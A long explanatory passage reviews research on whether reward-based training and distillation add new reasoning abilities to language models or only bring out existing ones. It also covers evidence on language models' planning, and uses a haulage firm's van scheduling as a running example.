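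Akgül and colleagues found even fewer disagreements, at 1% to 4% of positions in four pairs of models. The trained model's top token was typically the base model's second choice and almost always among its top five. Disagreements occurred mostly where the base model was uncertain. When they used the trained model's token wherever the two disagreed, the base model matched the trained model's score exactly. This was inevitable because, under greedy decoding, those substitutions reproduce the trained model's answer word for word.

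All 1,920 answers that Zhang and colleagues produced with borrowed tokens began with "Alright", as the trained model's answers usually did. Forcing the base model to start with that word, with no other help, raised pass@1 to 13.2%, which is 35% of the gain. This figure is unstable. Forcing "Alright, I" brought the score to only 11.6%, or 17% of the gain, and the base model's own score varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% from run to run.

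The borrowed tokens after the first word added another 5.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.1 to 7.6. Most of these tokens were not obvious signs of reasoning. In a sample of successful answers to problems the base model had always failed, about three-quarters of the changes were ordinary differences in wording, and only about 2% were openings or pauses such as "Wait".

The trained model used "Wait" almost six times per answer, compared with 0.3 times for the base model. Zhang and colleagues tried to copy this habit by making the base model write "Wait" whenever it started a new heading right after a formula. Accuracy fell from 10.0% to 4.5%, and adding the "Alright" opening lowered it to 0.3%. Pausing to check an answer is useful after a mistake, but this rule could also distract the model from correct work. The budget forcing in the s1 project had helped by inserting the same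 word, but only when the model was about to stop, and only after fine-tuning on worked solutions.

Power sampling, which favours complete answers that the model considers likely, recovered none of the gain on AIME. With Qwen3-4B-Base, it scored 9.6% on the 2024 problems and 13.8% on the 2025 problems, while greedy decoding scored 16.7% and 13.3%. More of its answers got stuck in repetition or ended without a result. On the easier MATH-500, it beat ordinary sampling by 2 to 4 points with three models but scored about 8 to 12 points below reinforcement learning. Karan and Du had reported much larger gains, though most of theirs came from lowering the temperature. Zhang and colleagues' ordinary samples already used a temperature of 0.6, so their baseline probably included part of that benefit.

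The trained model's answers were also less varied. Over 16 attempts at a problem, the base model produced 15.6 distinct openings on average, and the trained model produced 3.2. Borrowing tokens kept more of the variety, with an average of 9.7 openings. With 256 attempts at each problem, this method solved 67.5% of the problems at least once, compared with 61.4% for the trained model.

Most of these results come from one pair of models and one competition. The researchers repeated the borrowing test on MATH-500 with a larger Qwen model and a Llama model, and borrowing recovered 89% and 87% of the gain. They tested the opening word and the "Wait" rules only on Qwen3-4B. The method also can't replace training, because it needs the trained model at every step.

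### What distillation changes

Venhoff and colleagues studied whether a base model can already perform the steps that a reasoning model trained from it has learned to use. They examined nine such pairs of models. Four of the reasoning models were trained with reinforcement learning alone, four by distillation on DeepSeek-R1's answers, and one with both.

They first sorted each reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 recurring types of step using a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that finds a limited set of patterns in another network's activations. For each type, they trained a steering vector, a direction added to the base model's activations to make it take that kind of step. The base model generated each answer, while the reasoning model's activations determined when to add a vector and which one. They added vectors only where the two models preferred different tokens.

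For the four pairs trained by reinforcement learning, this recovered about 76% of the difference in accuracy on three mathematics tests. The paper gives 11% for distilled models, but the four purely distilled pairs in its results average 8.5%, and the average reaches 11% only if the model trained both ways is included.

Different base models can't explain it, because three of the pairs share Qwen2.5-32B. That model scored 61% on MATH-500 without steering. Steering raised its score to 82% when guided by the version trained with reinforcement learning, but only to 66% when guided by the distilled version. Those two versions scored 96% and 97.5% themselves.

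Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform, while distillation teaches it new steps or changes existing ones. Their control tests support part of this conclusion. With two of the RL-trained pairs, they replaced the vectors with random directions of the same length, and accuracy fell below the base model's. When they kept the right vectors but chose the types of step at random, they recovered only 20% to 28% of the difference, compared with about 77% for the full method.

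The conclusion about distillation is less secure. The researchers acknowledge that their method of finding vectors may work badly for distilled models. R1's writing style may also be further from the base model's, so a few vectors would capture less of it even if the underlying steps were familiar. Familiarity seems to matter, since steering recovered almost nothing with the two smallest distilled models but 15% to 20% with the two largest. The 29 traces that helped only the largest Qwen model fit the same pattern. A few demonstrations can bring out an ability that a large model already has, but a small model may need to learn it from scratch.

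### When each kind of training suits

RLVR needs a reliable verifier and a model that sometimes succeeds. Supervised fine-tuning needs neither, but it needs good demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues recovered less when the examples came from a weaker model.

A model that almost never succeeds can learn first from demonstrations and then from rewards, as some of Qu's small models did. DeepSeek combined the methods to make R1 more readable than R1-Zero, which reasoned well but wrote badly, sometimes mixing English and Chinese in one answer. DeepSeek first trained R1 on thousands of example conversations, then alternated between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning.

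A model may also need certain behaviours before rewards can help. Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, identified four that expert humans and strong models share: checking results, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals and working backwards from the goal. They found that reinforcement learning depends on the base model already showing such behaviours. The GRPO formula suggests why. If none of the sixteen attempts goes back to repair a route, the algorithm has no successful repair to reward.

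A clear improvement in a model's score doesn't prove that it learned from the rewards. In *Spurious Rewards*, Rulin Shao and colleagues (2025) found that rewards with no useful connection to correctness could still raise scores, but only in some model families. When rewards are random, the advantages cancel out on average, so any consistent gain must come from a side effect of the training. For example, the training may strengthen habits the model already had that happen to suit the test.

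Results from one model family may not carry over to another. Morris and colleagues found that Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance, and suggested that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pre-training. In Akgül and colleagues' tests, GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on six mathematics tests from 35.1% to 41.0%, while Mistral-7B's stayed at about 5.5%. Much of the research on small trained changes uses Qwen models and mathematics, so it is weak evidence of how a different model would learn a task such as scheduling vans.

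The haulage firm could use RLVR if it can train its model and has records of many past delivery days, because the model succeeds often enough. The firm should first read some of the attempts to see whether the model ever checks an arrival time or moves a stop that doesn't fit. If it never does, the firm could start with a few worked schedules that include such repairs. During training, the firm should watch how many groups contain both valid and invalid schedules, because the model learns only from those groups.

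To test whether the verifier's verdicts cause any improvement, the firm can train a second copy of the model with the verdicts shuffled within each group, then compare both copies on held-out days. Before either run, the firm should add the missing rule about drivers' breaks to the verifier, or training will reward schedules that violate that rule.

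## Whether training adds abilities or only brings them out

Suppose the haulage firm trains its model with rewards, and the share of valid schedules rises from 12.5% to 50%, then levels off. If rewards only make a model more likely to produce what it already could, more of the same training won't help on days for which the model never finds a valid schedule. The firm should then supply new material, such as worked schedules or easier practice days. If rewards can also teach new methods, longer training may be enough.

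Li and Liu call bringing out an existing ability *capability elicitation* and adding a new one *capability creation*. Knowing the training method isn't enough to tell which happened. Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own answers mostly makes existing behaviour more frequent, but fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions may introduce new behaviour.

### What rewards can do near the original model

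A penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model, like the one DeepSeek used, can limit what rewards achieve. Let p0(y) be this reference model's probability of giving answer y, q(y) the trained model's probability, and R(y) the reward. Training looks for the q that maximises

Σ q(y) R(y) − β Σ q(y) log[q(y) / p0(y)]

The first sum is the average reward. The second, the KL divergence, measures how far the trained model has moved, and β sets the strength of the penalty. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total, so R(y) − β log[q(y) / p0(y)] has the same value for every answer. Rearranging gives the formula that Li and Liu use:

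q(y) = p0(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β). At β = 0.2 the factor is about 148. A success rate of 12.5% then rises to 95%, but a rate of one in a million rises only to about 0.015%, or one in 6,700.

Few training runs use a penalty this strong. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) gives 0.001 as the standard value of β. At that value the factor is e¹⁰⁰⁰, so the formula hardly limits anything. In practice, the limit is that an algorithm can reward only the answers that the model writes. If the model succeeds once in a million attempts, about one in 62,500 groups of 16 attempts contains a success. If every problem had been that hard for R1-Zero, only about five attempts in its whole training run would have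 succeeded.

The formula also implies that pass@k should not fall for any k, because the chance of success rises on every problem that the reference model can solve at all. But the formula treats each problem separately, whereas a network uses the same parameters for all of them. Training on one delivery day can therefore make the model worse at another, or better at one that it has never solved. Most of the dispute is about how often each of these happens.

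### Base models catch up when they get enough attempts

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case that RLVR only reweights answers the base model could already produce. It compares models before and after training on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The mathematics experiments used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B, on six tests ranging from GSM8K to the 2024 AIME, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem.

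The trained models did better with a single attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and then overtook them. On the Minerva mathematics test, the largest base model led by about nine points at 128 attempts. The trained models also solved few problems that the base models did not. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained version solved 19, all among those 23.

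Lucky guesses could produce the same pattern, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, which a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, they found at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of the base model's 25 such problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. On AIME, they first removed problems that a model could guess without reasoning. The base model then had a valid chain for five of six problems (leaving out one unclear case), and the trained model had one for four of six.

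The loss grew as training continued. On olympiad-style problems used in training, Qwen2.5-7B's pass@1 rose from 9.9% to 42.5% over 450 updates, while its pass@256 fell from 67.2% to 64.3%. On unseen problems from the same collection, pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. Raising the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's recovered only a little of the loss. By contrast, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every k Yue and colleagues tested. They conclude that distillation can introduce new reasoning and that current RLVR does not.

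In their own results, base models don't always overtake the trained ones when given many attempts. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with six reinforcement learning algorithms, and every trained version solved slightly more of MATH500 within 256 attempts per problem than the base model did (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2%). On the unseen olympiad problems, three of the six matched or slightly beat the base model. These differences are tiny, but they suggest that whether and when the base model overtakes depends on the test and on how long the training runs.

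Zhang and colleagues, who had borrowed single tokens from a trained model, repeated the comparison in 2026 on 120 AIME problems. The table shows the share of problems each model solved at least once.

| Attempts per problem | 4B base | 4B trained | 8B base | 8B trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.8% | 28.3% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 38.6% | 50.1% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 50.2% | 57.4% |
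| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% | 58.1% | 60.6% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 68.3% | 66.8% |

The base models needed between 128 and 256 attempts to match the trained model. A firm that makes at most 32 attempts each morning would therefore be better off with the trained model.

At 256 attempts, the hybrid that used the trained model's tokens beat both models in each pair, and with the larger pair it solved 72.5% of the problems. With the smaller pair, its lead over the base model could be due to chance, but its lead over the trained model was significant, so the training had produced useful choices that the trained model's pass@256 didn't reveal. Zhang and colleagues add that this doesn't prove those choices led to reasoning the base model could never have produced.

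### Counting only correct reasoning

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) object that pass@k is a bad measure of reasoning because correct answers can come from guessing. Answers to AIME problems, for example, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. Another language model, with 8 billion parameters, judged the chains, and the researchers checked some of its verdicts by hand.

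One comparison tested Qwen2.5-32B against a version trained by RLVR. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed ahead on a stricter measure at every k up to 1,024.

They also explain why rewarding only the final answer should improve the reasoning. Let p be the share of attempts with correct reasoning, a the chance that correct reasoning leads to the right answer, and b the chance that flawed reasoning does. In a large group, GRPO gives the two kinds of attempt these average advantages:

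correct reasoning: (1 − p)(a − b) / σ
flawed reasoning: −p(a − b) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With p = 30%, a = 90% and b = 20%, the averages are about +1.0 and −0.43. Some flawed attempts still earn rewards by luck, but training favours correct reasoning overall as long as a is larger than b.

This is a good reply to the claim that RLVR narrows what a model can do, but a weaker one to the claim that RLVR only reweights, because it also follows from the reweighting formula that the trained model will stay ahead at every k. The theorem likewise describes how correct reasoning becomes more frequent once the model produces some.

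Yue and colleagues' hand checks also support the opposite view, since they found valid reasoning behind most of the base model's rare successes. However, they checked only a few dozen problems, most of them easy by AIME standards. The automatic judge had to reject incomplete reasoning, so it may have marked down base models for omissions that a human reader would accept.

In the version of their paper published at ICLR in 2026, Wen and colleagues claim that RLVR can extend the range of solvable problems in programming as well as mathematics. This contradicts Yue and colleagues more directly, because they had found the same crossover in both fields, and a program can hardly pass a full set of tests by luck.

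### Tasks that start at zero

Another reply, made by Mingjie Liu and colleagues in *ProRL* (2025), is that the earlier experiments stopped too soon and covered too few subjects. They trained for much longer, and according to Sun, Cao and colleagues in *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), this extended what a model could solve on puzzles made of letters, where the base model did poorly. Longer training can't be the whole explanation, because it lowered pass@256 in the experiments by Yue and colleagues.

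Sun and colleagues looked for a task that could not have appeared in any model's pre-training data. They took *Manufactoria*, a 2010 computer game about factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry, and invented a programming language for its puzzles. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept any tape that contains a given sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed all 12,800 attempts, 128 at each of the 100 test puzzles, so its average success rate was probably below 0.03%.

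Ordinary RLVR, which rewarded only programs that passed every test, made no progress. Sun and colleagues then rewarded the model for the share of tests its program passed. Training on this reward alone stalled after about 100 updates, but by then the model very occasionally wrote a program that passed every test. They then switched to rewarding only such programs. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 updates before rising abruptly, and the trained model solved all 100 test puzzles.

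This is the clearest case of a model learning to do something it almost never did before. No stronger model supplied solutions, though the test results gave much more guidance than a single pass-or-fail verdict would. The test puzzles came from the same family as the training puzzles. On simulations of bouncing balls, training carried over fairly well to harder versions and to new combinations of practised features, but badly to problems that needed a qualitatively different idea, such as finding a starting position from which the ball repeats its path.

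Prakash and Buvanesh studied the same barrier with a simple graph problem. Ten branches of ten points each lead out from a centre, and the model must find the path to a named endpoint. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model never succeeded, and four reinforcement learning methods failed to change that, including two that reward individual steps. Those two methods estimate the value of a step by finishing the solution from there many times and counting the successes. When every continuation fails, every step gets the same value. The partial credit in *Manufactoria* avoided this problem because a program can pass only some of the tests.

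The researchers then kept the same algorithm but made half of the training problems easier, using graphs with five branches of five points. The model learned to solve the hard version. A model trained only on the easier graphs also reached about 65% on the hard ones, so some of what it learned carried over.

Other easy problems did not help. When the easy problems had only two branches, the model learned to explore two and then answer. When their branches were only two points long, it learned to look up the endpoint in the list of connections and never learned to backtrack. In both cases it solved the easy half of the training problems and none of the hard half.

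### Combining known skills

A model that solves a new kind of problem may have combined steps it could already perform. Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025) argued that reinforcement learning can teach a model to do this. Their model could already transform a string of text in several ways, and training with rewards taught it to apply one transformation to the result of another.

*Select and Improve* (2026) reports the opposite with chains of algebra problems, in which each answer feeds into the next problem. Reinforcement learning greatly improved results on chains of three to five parts when the fine-tuning before it had included some two-part chains. Without those two-part examples, it brought no improvement, even though the model could do each part. Most of Qu's models, which had learned two operations separately and never combined them, failed in the same way.

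Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, agree with Yuan. They wrote questions about invented people, each requiring one fact from the model's training and another from the prompt. Fine-tuning directly on such questions gave 90% accuracy on familiar types of question but only 18% when a question involved a relation the model had not practised. Models did much better on unfamiliar relations when they first learned to use each source separately and were then trained on the combined questions with reinforcement learning.

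Cheng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning created a new skill. But before that training began, the model with separate skills already answered 24% of the questions with unfamiliar relations and 35% of those with familiar ones. Reinforcement learning therefore had many successes to reward, whereas Qu's models produced almost none. This difference in starting success rate may explain much of the disagreement between these studies.

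The results also depend on what is rewarded. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained models to insert and delete items in data structures such as lists and search trees. Rewarding single operations improved those operations but hardly helped with sequences of them, while rewarding whole sequences improved both. In *OMEGA* (2025), a similar study of mathematics, models trained on two skills separately often scored above 69% on each, yet nearly always failed on problems that needed both. Scores on problems that needed a new strategy stayed near zero. The haulage firm should therefore reward complete schedules, even if it also gives the model practice in calculating arrival times.

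Once a model can combine two steps, training with rewards can teach it to combine more. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins pairs of existing problems so that solving the second requires the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs reached 69% accuracy, compared with 40% after ordinary RLVR. For a 30-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 78%, compared with 58%.

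The structure of the combination matters as well as its length. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used the Countdown game, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. Training carried over to larger sets of numbers and to expressions with structures the model had not seen. Models first learned expressions that split the work evenly between two parts. They continued to have trouble when most of the work lay in the right-hand part, even with the same number of levels.

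### Training at the edge of what a model can do

Researchers usually don't know what data a commercial model was pre-trained on, so they can't be sure that any skill is new to it. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch. The models had 100 million parameters and were pre-trained on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems, each with two to ten arithmetic operations. The researchers then trained them with reinforcement learning on problems from one of four difficulty ranges. A program checked every step as well as the answer, so lucky guesses didn't count.

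On problems with two to ten operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, the same pattern Yue and colleagues had found. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 on problems with more than ten operations, even those with 15 to 20, where the original model scored close to zero. The 11-to-14 range was at the model's *edge of competence*, meaning it usually failed in one attempt but sometimes succeeded when given many attempts. Training on much easier or much harder problems worked less well.

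The researchers also tested whether skills would carry over to problems with a different setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. When 0.1% or less of the pre-training data came from the new setting, reinforcement learning failed in that setting. When 1% did, all of it two-operation problems, the model could, after reinforcement learning, solve problems in the new setting with up to 20 operations.

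*Mid-training* is one way to supply such material. It continues next-token training on a narrower set of data, close to the tasks that reinforcement learning will use. With the same total computation, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. These results come from tiny models and one kind of problem, but changing only the difficulty of the problems reproduced both sides' results within the same experiment.

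A *curriculum* gives a model harder training problems as it improves. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used one on five models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. They first gave each model 256 attempts at every mathematics problem and sorted the problems by how soon it found a correct answer. They then fine-tuned it on a stronger model's solutions to just 20 problems, half of which it rarely solved and half of which were just beyond its ability. Next, they trained it with reinforcement learning on a range of problems that included enough solvable ones to provide rewards. They repeated the cycle three times.

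On AIME and MATH500, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Rewards alone can't explain the improvement, because the written solutions brought in outside knowledge. But a model may need very little of it, about 60 solutions in this case.

The haulage firm can sort its past delivery days in the same way. It can use days that the model solves in some attempts for reward training as they are. For days that the model never solves, the firm can write easier versions with six stops instead of twelve, keeping both vans and the tight time windows. Removing the windows would also make a day easier, but the model might then learn only to send each van to the nearest stop. If the shorter days don't help, the firm could give partial credit for each constraint that a schedule meets, or write a few worked schedules for the hardest days.

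### What the two sides still dispute

Both sides accept that RLVR makes a model more reliable on problems it already solves sometimes, and that a model learns nothing directly from pass-or-fail rewards on a problem if every attempt fails. Yue and colleagues restrict their conclusion to current methods and suggest that better exploration, larger training runs and feedback over several turns might overcome the limit. Sun and colleagues, whose model went from zero to complete success, agree that reinforcement learning mainly sharpens existing skills when the tasks are easier or the training set-up is weaker.

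Part of the remaining disagreement is about definitions. The *Manufactoria* model learned to write programs it had not produced in 12,800 attempts. Under Li and Liu's definition, this counts as creation because complete solutions came within practical reach. Someone who asks only whether the model already had the component skills could call the same result elicitation.

The remaining disagreement is about facts. Wen and colleagues report that RLVR extends what models can solve on ordinary mathematics and programming tests, while Yue and colleagues found that base models catch up on both. Nobody has yet shown reliable transfer to problems that need an unfamiliar strategy, and both *OMEGA* and Sun and colleagues found that models mostly fail on such problems. The clearest gains come from artificial tasks, and all of these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they are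 weak evidence about the much larger training runs behind the leading commercial models.

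## Getting usable plans from a model

The haulage firm needs a set of decisions that meets every constraint. Automated planning, a branch of computer science much older than language models, defines such problems precisely enough for a program to check any answer.

### A planning problem and an invalid plan

A planning problem consists of an initial state, some actions and a goal. A *state* is a list of the facts that are true at one moment. Each action has *preconditions*, which must be true before the action can happen, and *effects*, the facts it changes. In a valid plan, every action's preconditions are true when its turn comes, and the final state meets the goal. Researchers usually write these problems in a formal language called PDDL.

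Suppose blocks A and B are on the table and block C is on A. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. The only action is to move one block to the table or onto another block. Nothing may be on top of the block that moves or the block it lands on.

A model might suggest moving C to the table, then A onto B, then B onto C. This plan sounds reasonable because the first move frees A and each of the other two achieves half the goal.

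| Step | Preconditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Move C to the table | Nothing is on C: true | All three blocks are on the table |
| Move A onto B | Nothing is on A or B: true | A is on B |
| Move B onto C | Nothing is on B: false, because A is | The plan is invalid |

Swapping the last two moves makes the plan valid. The move that caused the problem was legal when the model chose it, so checking each move as it came up would not have prevented the failure.

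Finding a plan is usually much harder than checking one. Three blocks can be arranged in 13 ways, but ten can be arranged in about 59 million. The firm has about 6.2 billion ways to divide its twelve stops between two vans and order them. Its problem also involves clock times and loads, which PDDL can't express without extensions.

### Evidence of planning inside the network

A model writing the second line of a rhyming couplet could choose the rhyming word first and write towards it, or write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for signs that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses the rhyme first. They approximated the model's computation with a substitute network made of *features*, units that often respond to one recognisable concept.

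Given a first line ending in "grab it", Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku began the second line. Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* reports that when the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the line ended in "habit" instead. When they suppressed the feature for the rhyme, it ended in "jaguar".

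They also suppressed both planned words and activated a "green" feature from another poem. This intervention affected the predicted final word only at the line break. Replacing the planned word could also change the words before it, which suggests that the model had been writing towards the word it had planned.

The researchers found planned words in about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan or their method missed some plans. The method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose successful cases to present.

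Later studies have tested whether other models do the same. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set two conditions for planning in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. In *forward planning*, an internal representation of a future word causes the model to write that word later. In *backward planning*, the representation also causes the model to write words that prepare for the future word. Reading a future word from the hidden states is not enough to show planning, because the future words of a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6 are predictable even though it doesn't need to plan.

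In one test, Qwen-3 models had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". To write "an" rather than "a", the model has to anticipate "accountant". Only the largest model analysed, with 14 billion parameters, wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, and the two smallest always wrote "a". In the models that failed, amplifying the features for the planned word fivefold made "an" much more likely, so part of the mechanism was present even in models that rarely showed the ability.

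Couplets were harder for the Qwen models. The larger ones rhymed more than half the time and often identified a rhyme early, but they rarely built the line towards it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) found a similar gap between identifying a rhyme and using it in the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. The researchers could read the future rhyme from the models' hidden states at the line break, more easily in larger models, but only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information to choose the final word. The other models kept referring back to the word they had to rhyme with.

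*What's the plan?* (2026) reports more positive results. It tested 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, adding steering vectors calculated from average differences in activations. In all 23 models, the vectors changed both the planned word and the words leading to it. Perhaps many models can write towards a target that researchers impose but seldom form one without steering. Hanna and Ameisen's results fit this explanation, since they found some planning of both kinds when they steered Qwen models towards a chosen word in prose.

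All of these experiments concern a word or a single line. They are good evidence that some models look ahead, but none of them tested anything like a delivery schedule, which requires many decisions that depend on one another.

### From "can't plan" to matching specialised planners

Between 2022 and 2024, several studies concluded that language models couldn't reliably solve even simple planning problems. Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues built the PlanBench benchmark, whose block-stacking problems had at most five blocks and needed at most 16 steps. In a 2024 position paper, Kambhampati and colleagues argued that language models can't plan unaided but can help in a larger system where other programs check their suggestions. In their view, the models produced text that resembled plans without working through the consequences of each action.

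This conclusion was reasonable for the models of the time, but it no longer holds for the best ones. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new problems in eight domains, using the settings of a 2023 planning competition. Some problems had hundreds of blocks and required more than 1,000 steps. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. They compared the models with three conventional planners, each limited to 30 minutes per problem. They also replaced every meaningful name with a random string, which makes no difference to a conventional planner but removes clues that a language model might use.

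| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini's lead over Scorpion Maidu, the best planner, comes from two domains with repetitive plans, making sandwiches and tightening nuts. Gemini solved 36 more problems than the planner in those two domains, but 25 fewer across the other six. In Transport, the domain most like the haulage firm's work, Gemini solved 30 of 45 problems and the planner solved 33.

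Gemini might have recognised the disguised problems from its training data, but that can't explain most of its success. Its written reasoning showed that it often identified four of the eight domains despite the random names. Yet with those names, it solved seven fewer problems in these four domains and seven fewer in the other four.

The conventional planners usually took seconds on one processor core, while the language models needed large clusters of specialised chips. The test accepted any valid plan, however long, and Corrêa and colleagues note that conventional planners are still much better at finding the shortest one. They did not test problems involving time or quantities. A firm that wants to save fuel and meet time windows needs short plans that also account for time and quantities.

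Models do worse when they have to discover what actions are available. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 327 retail tasks with a collection of 1,665 software tools. A model must search for tools, use them to collect information, and work out which other tools it needs. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best accuracy at 77.06%, and GPT-5.4 reached 51.90%. When the researchers disabled tools so that only the longest route to the answer remained, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell to 11.36%.

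In 72.4% of its failures, GPT-5.4 obtained some useful information, then made an unhelpful tool call and never made progress again. Across the models whose failures the researchers analysed, the search results already included a useful tool before 78% of the unhelpful calls, but the models didn't choose it. Models that more often searched backwards from the desired result tended to score higher, although a comparison of only ten models can't show that searching backwards caused the difference.

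*PlanningBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the firm's needs. It generates planning problems of more than 30 types, including staff rotas, routes and emergency response, and gives each problem a checklist of everything the plan must satisfy. Even the strongest models tested solved a limited share of the problems, because a choice that satisfied one constraint could break another. Reinforcement learning on these problems also improved the models' scores on travel-planning benchmarks they had not trained on. Training was more stable when a problem had a clearly defined best answer, so the firm might do better to reward the shortest valid schedule than any valid one.

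### Two planning abilities

A single score can hide which part of planning is difficult for a model. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used ACPBench-Hard, a benchmark of 1,040 items, 130 for each of eight types of planning question. They tested open-weight models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families, with up to 27 billion parameters, under three conditions: answering directly, reasoning in writing first, and working in a scratchpad, where the model kept files of the states it had visited, the options still to explore and the dead ends.

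The researchers then asked whether one underlying ability could explain the pattern of right and wrong answers. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty from the answers. Their preferred model has two abilities and multiplies the chances of success on each:

P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Here θ is an ability, b is the question's difficulty on the same scale, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the difference θ − b into a probability. Suppose a model is 3 points above the required level on one ability and 2 below on the other. The two probabilities are 95% and 12%, and multiplying them gives about an 11% chance of a correct answer. Raising the stronger ability by 2 points increases this only to 12%.

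This model had the best scores on two standard measures that reward a good fit and penalise extra parameters. A version in which strength on one ability could make up for weakness on the other fitted little better than a model with a single ability. A model with four abilities predicted unseen answers slightly better than one with two, but the researchers judged the gain too small to justify the complexity.

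They call the first ability *operational reasoning*. It covers questions such as which actions are possible now, what an action changes, and where a proposed plan first breaks a rule. The other, *structural enumeration*, concerns the whole set of states that some sequence of actions could reach. Its tasks include finding an action that can never become possible and finding a *landmark*, a fact that every successful plan must make true at some point. In the block problem, every valid plan must clear A, because C starts on top of it.

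A regression estimated how model size and each condition were associated with the two abilities. The figures are changes on the ability scales.

| Change | Operational reasoning | Structural enumeration |
|---|---|---|
| One-unit increase in the logarithm of model size | +4.34 | +0.07 |
| Written reasoning instead of a direct answer | +1.81 | −0.39 |
| Scratchpad instead of a direct answer | +1.97 | −1.19 |

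Larger models and written reasoning greatly improved judgments about local actions but hardly improved judgments about what was reachable. In one test with written reasoning, a model had to name an action that could never become possible in a problem about transporting packages. It chose a flight that was possible immediately. It correctly noted that aeroplanes can fly only between airports, but it inferred which places were airports from the aeroplane's location instead of using the list in the problem.

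### What the hidden states reveal

Huang and colleagues also examined whether the Qwen models had information they did not use. They trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's hidden states, to predict whether a proposed answer was valid. The probe was right 66% of the time, while the models' judgements of the same answers were right 50% of the time. In 32% of cases, the probe was right and the model was wrong.

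The gap was clearest for questions about the state that follows an action, where the probe reached 88%. It reached 71% for facts that might be reachable, but only about 58% for landmarks and for actions that might become possible. The models therefore seem to have had usable information about local actions that didn't show up in their answers, but much less about reachability.

This is weaker evidence of a latent ability than it may seem. The probe learned from labelled answers, and a classifier can pick up information that the model itself never uses, as Ma and Rui found with rhymes. The probe also only judged proposed answers, which is easier than producing them. With written reasoning, the models' accuracy on actions that can never become possible was 63% when they answered yes or no, but only 3% when they had to name such an action. The 50% figure is an average that includes very small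 models and direct answers, so it doesn't show the best that written reasoning could achieve.

A later experiment tested whether the probe was useful in practice. The researchers gave Qwen3.5-27B a complete, verified list of what was reachable. If the probe could distinguish missing knowledge from unexpressed knowledge, the list should have corrected a larger share of the answers where knowledge seemed to be missing. It corrected 14.3% of those and 12.2% of the others, which is not a significant difference.

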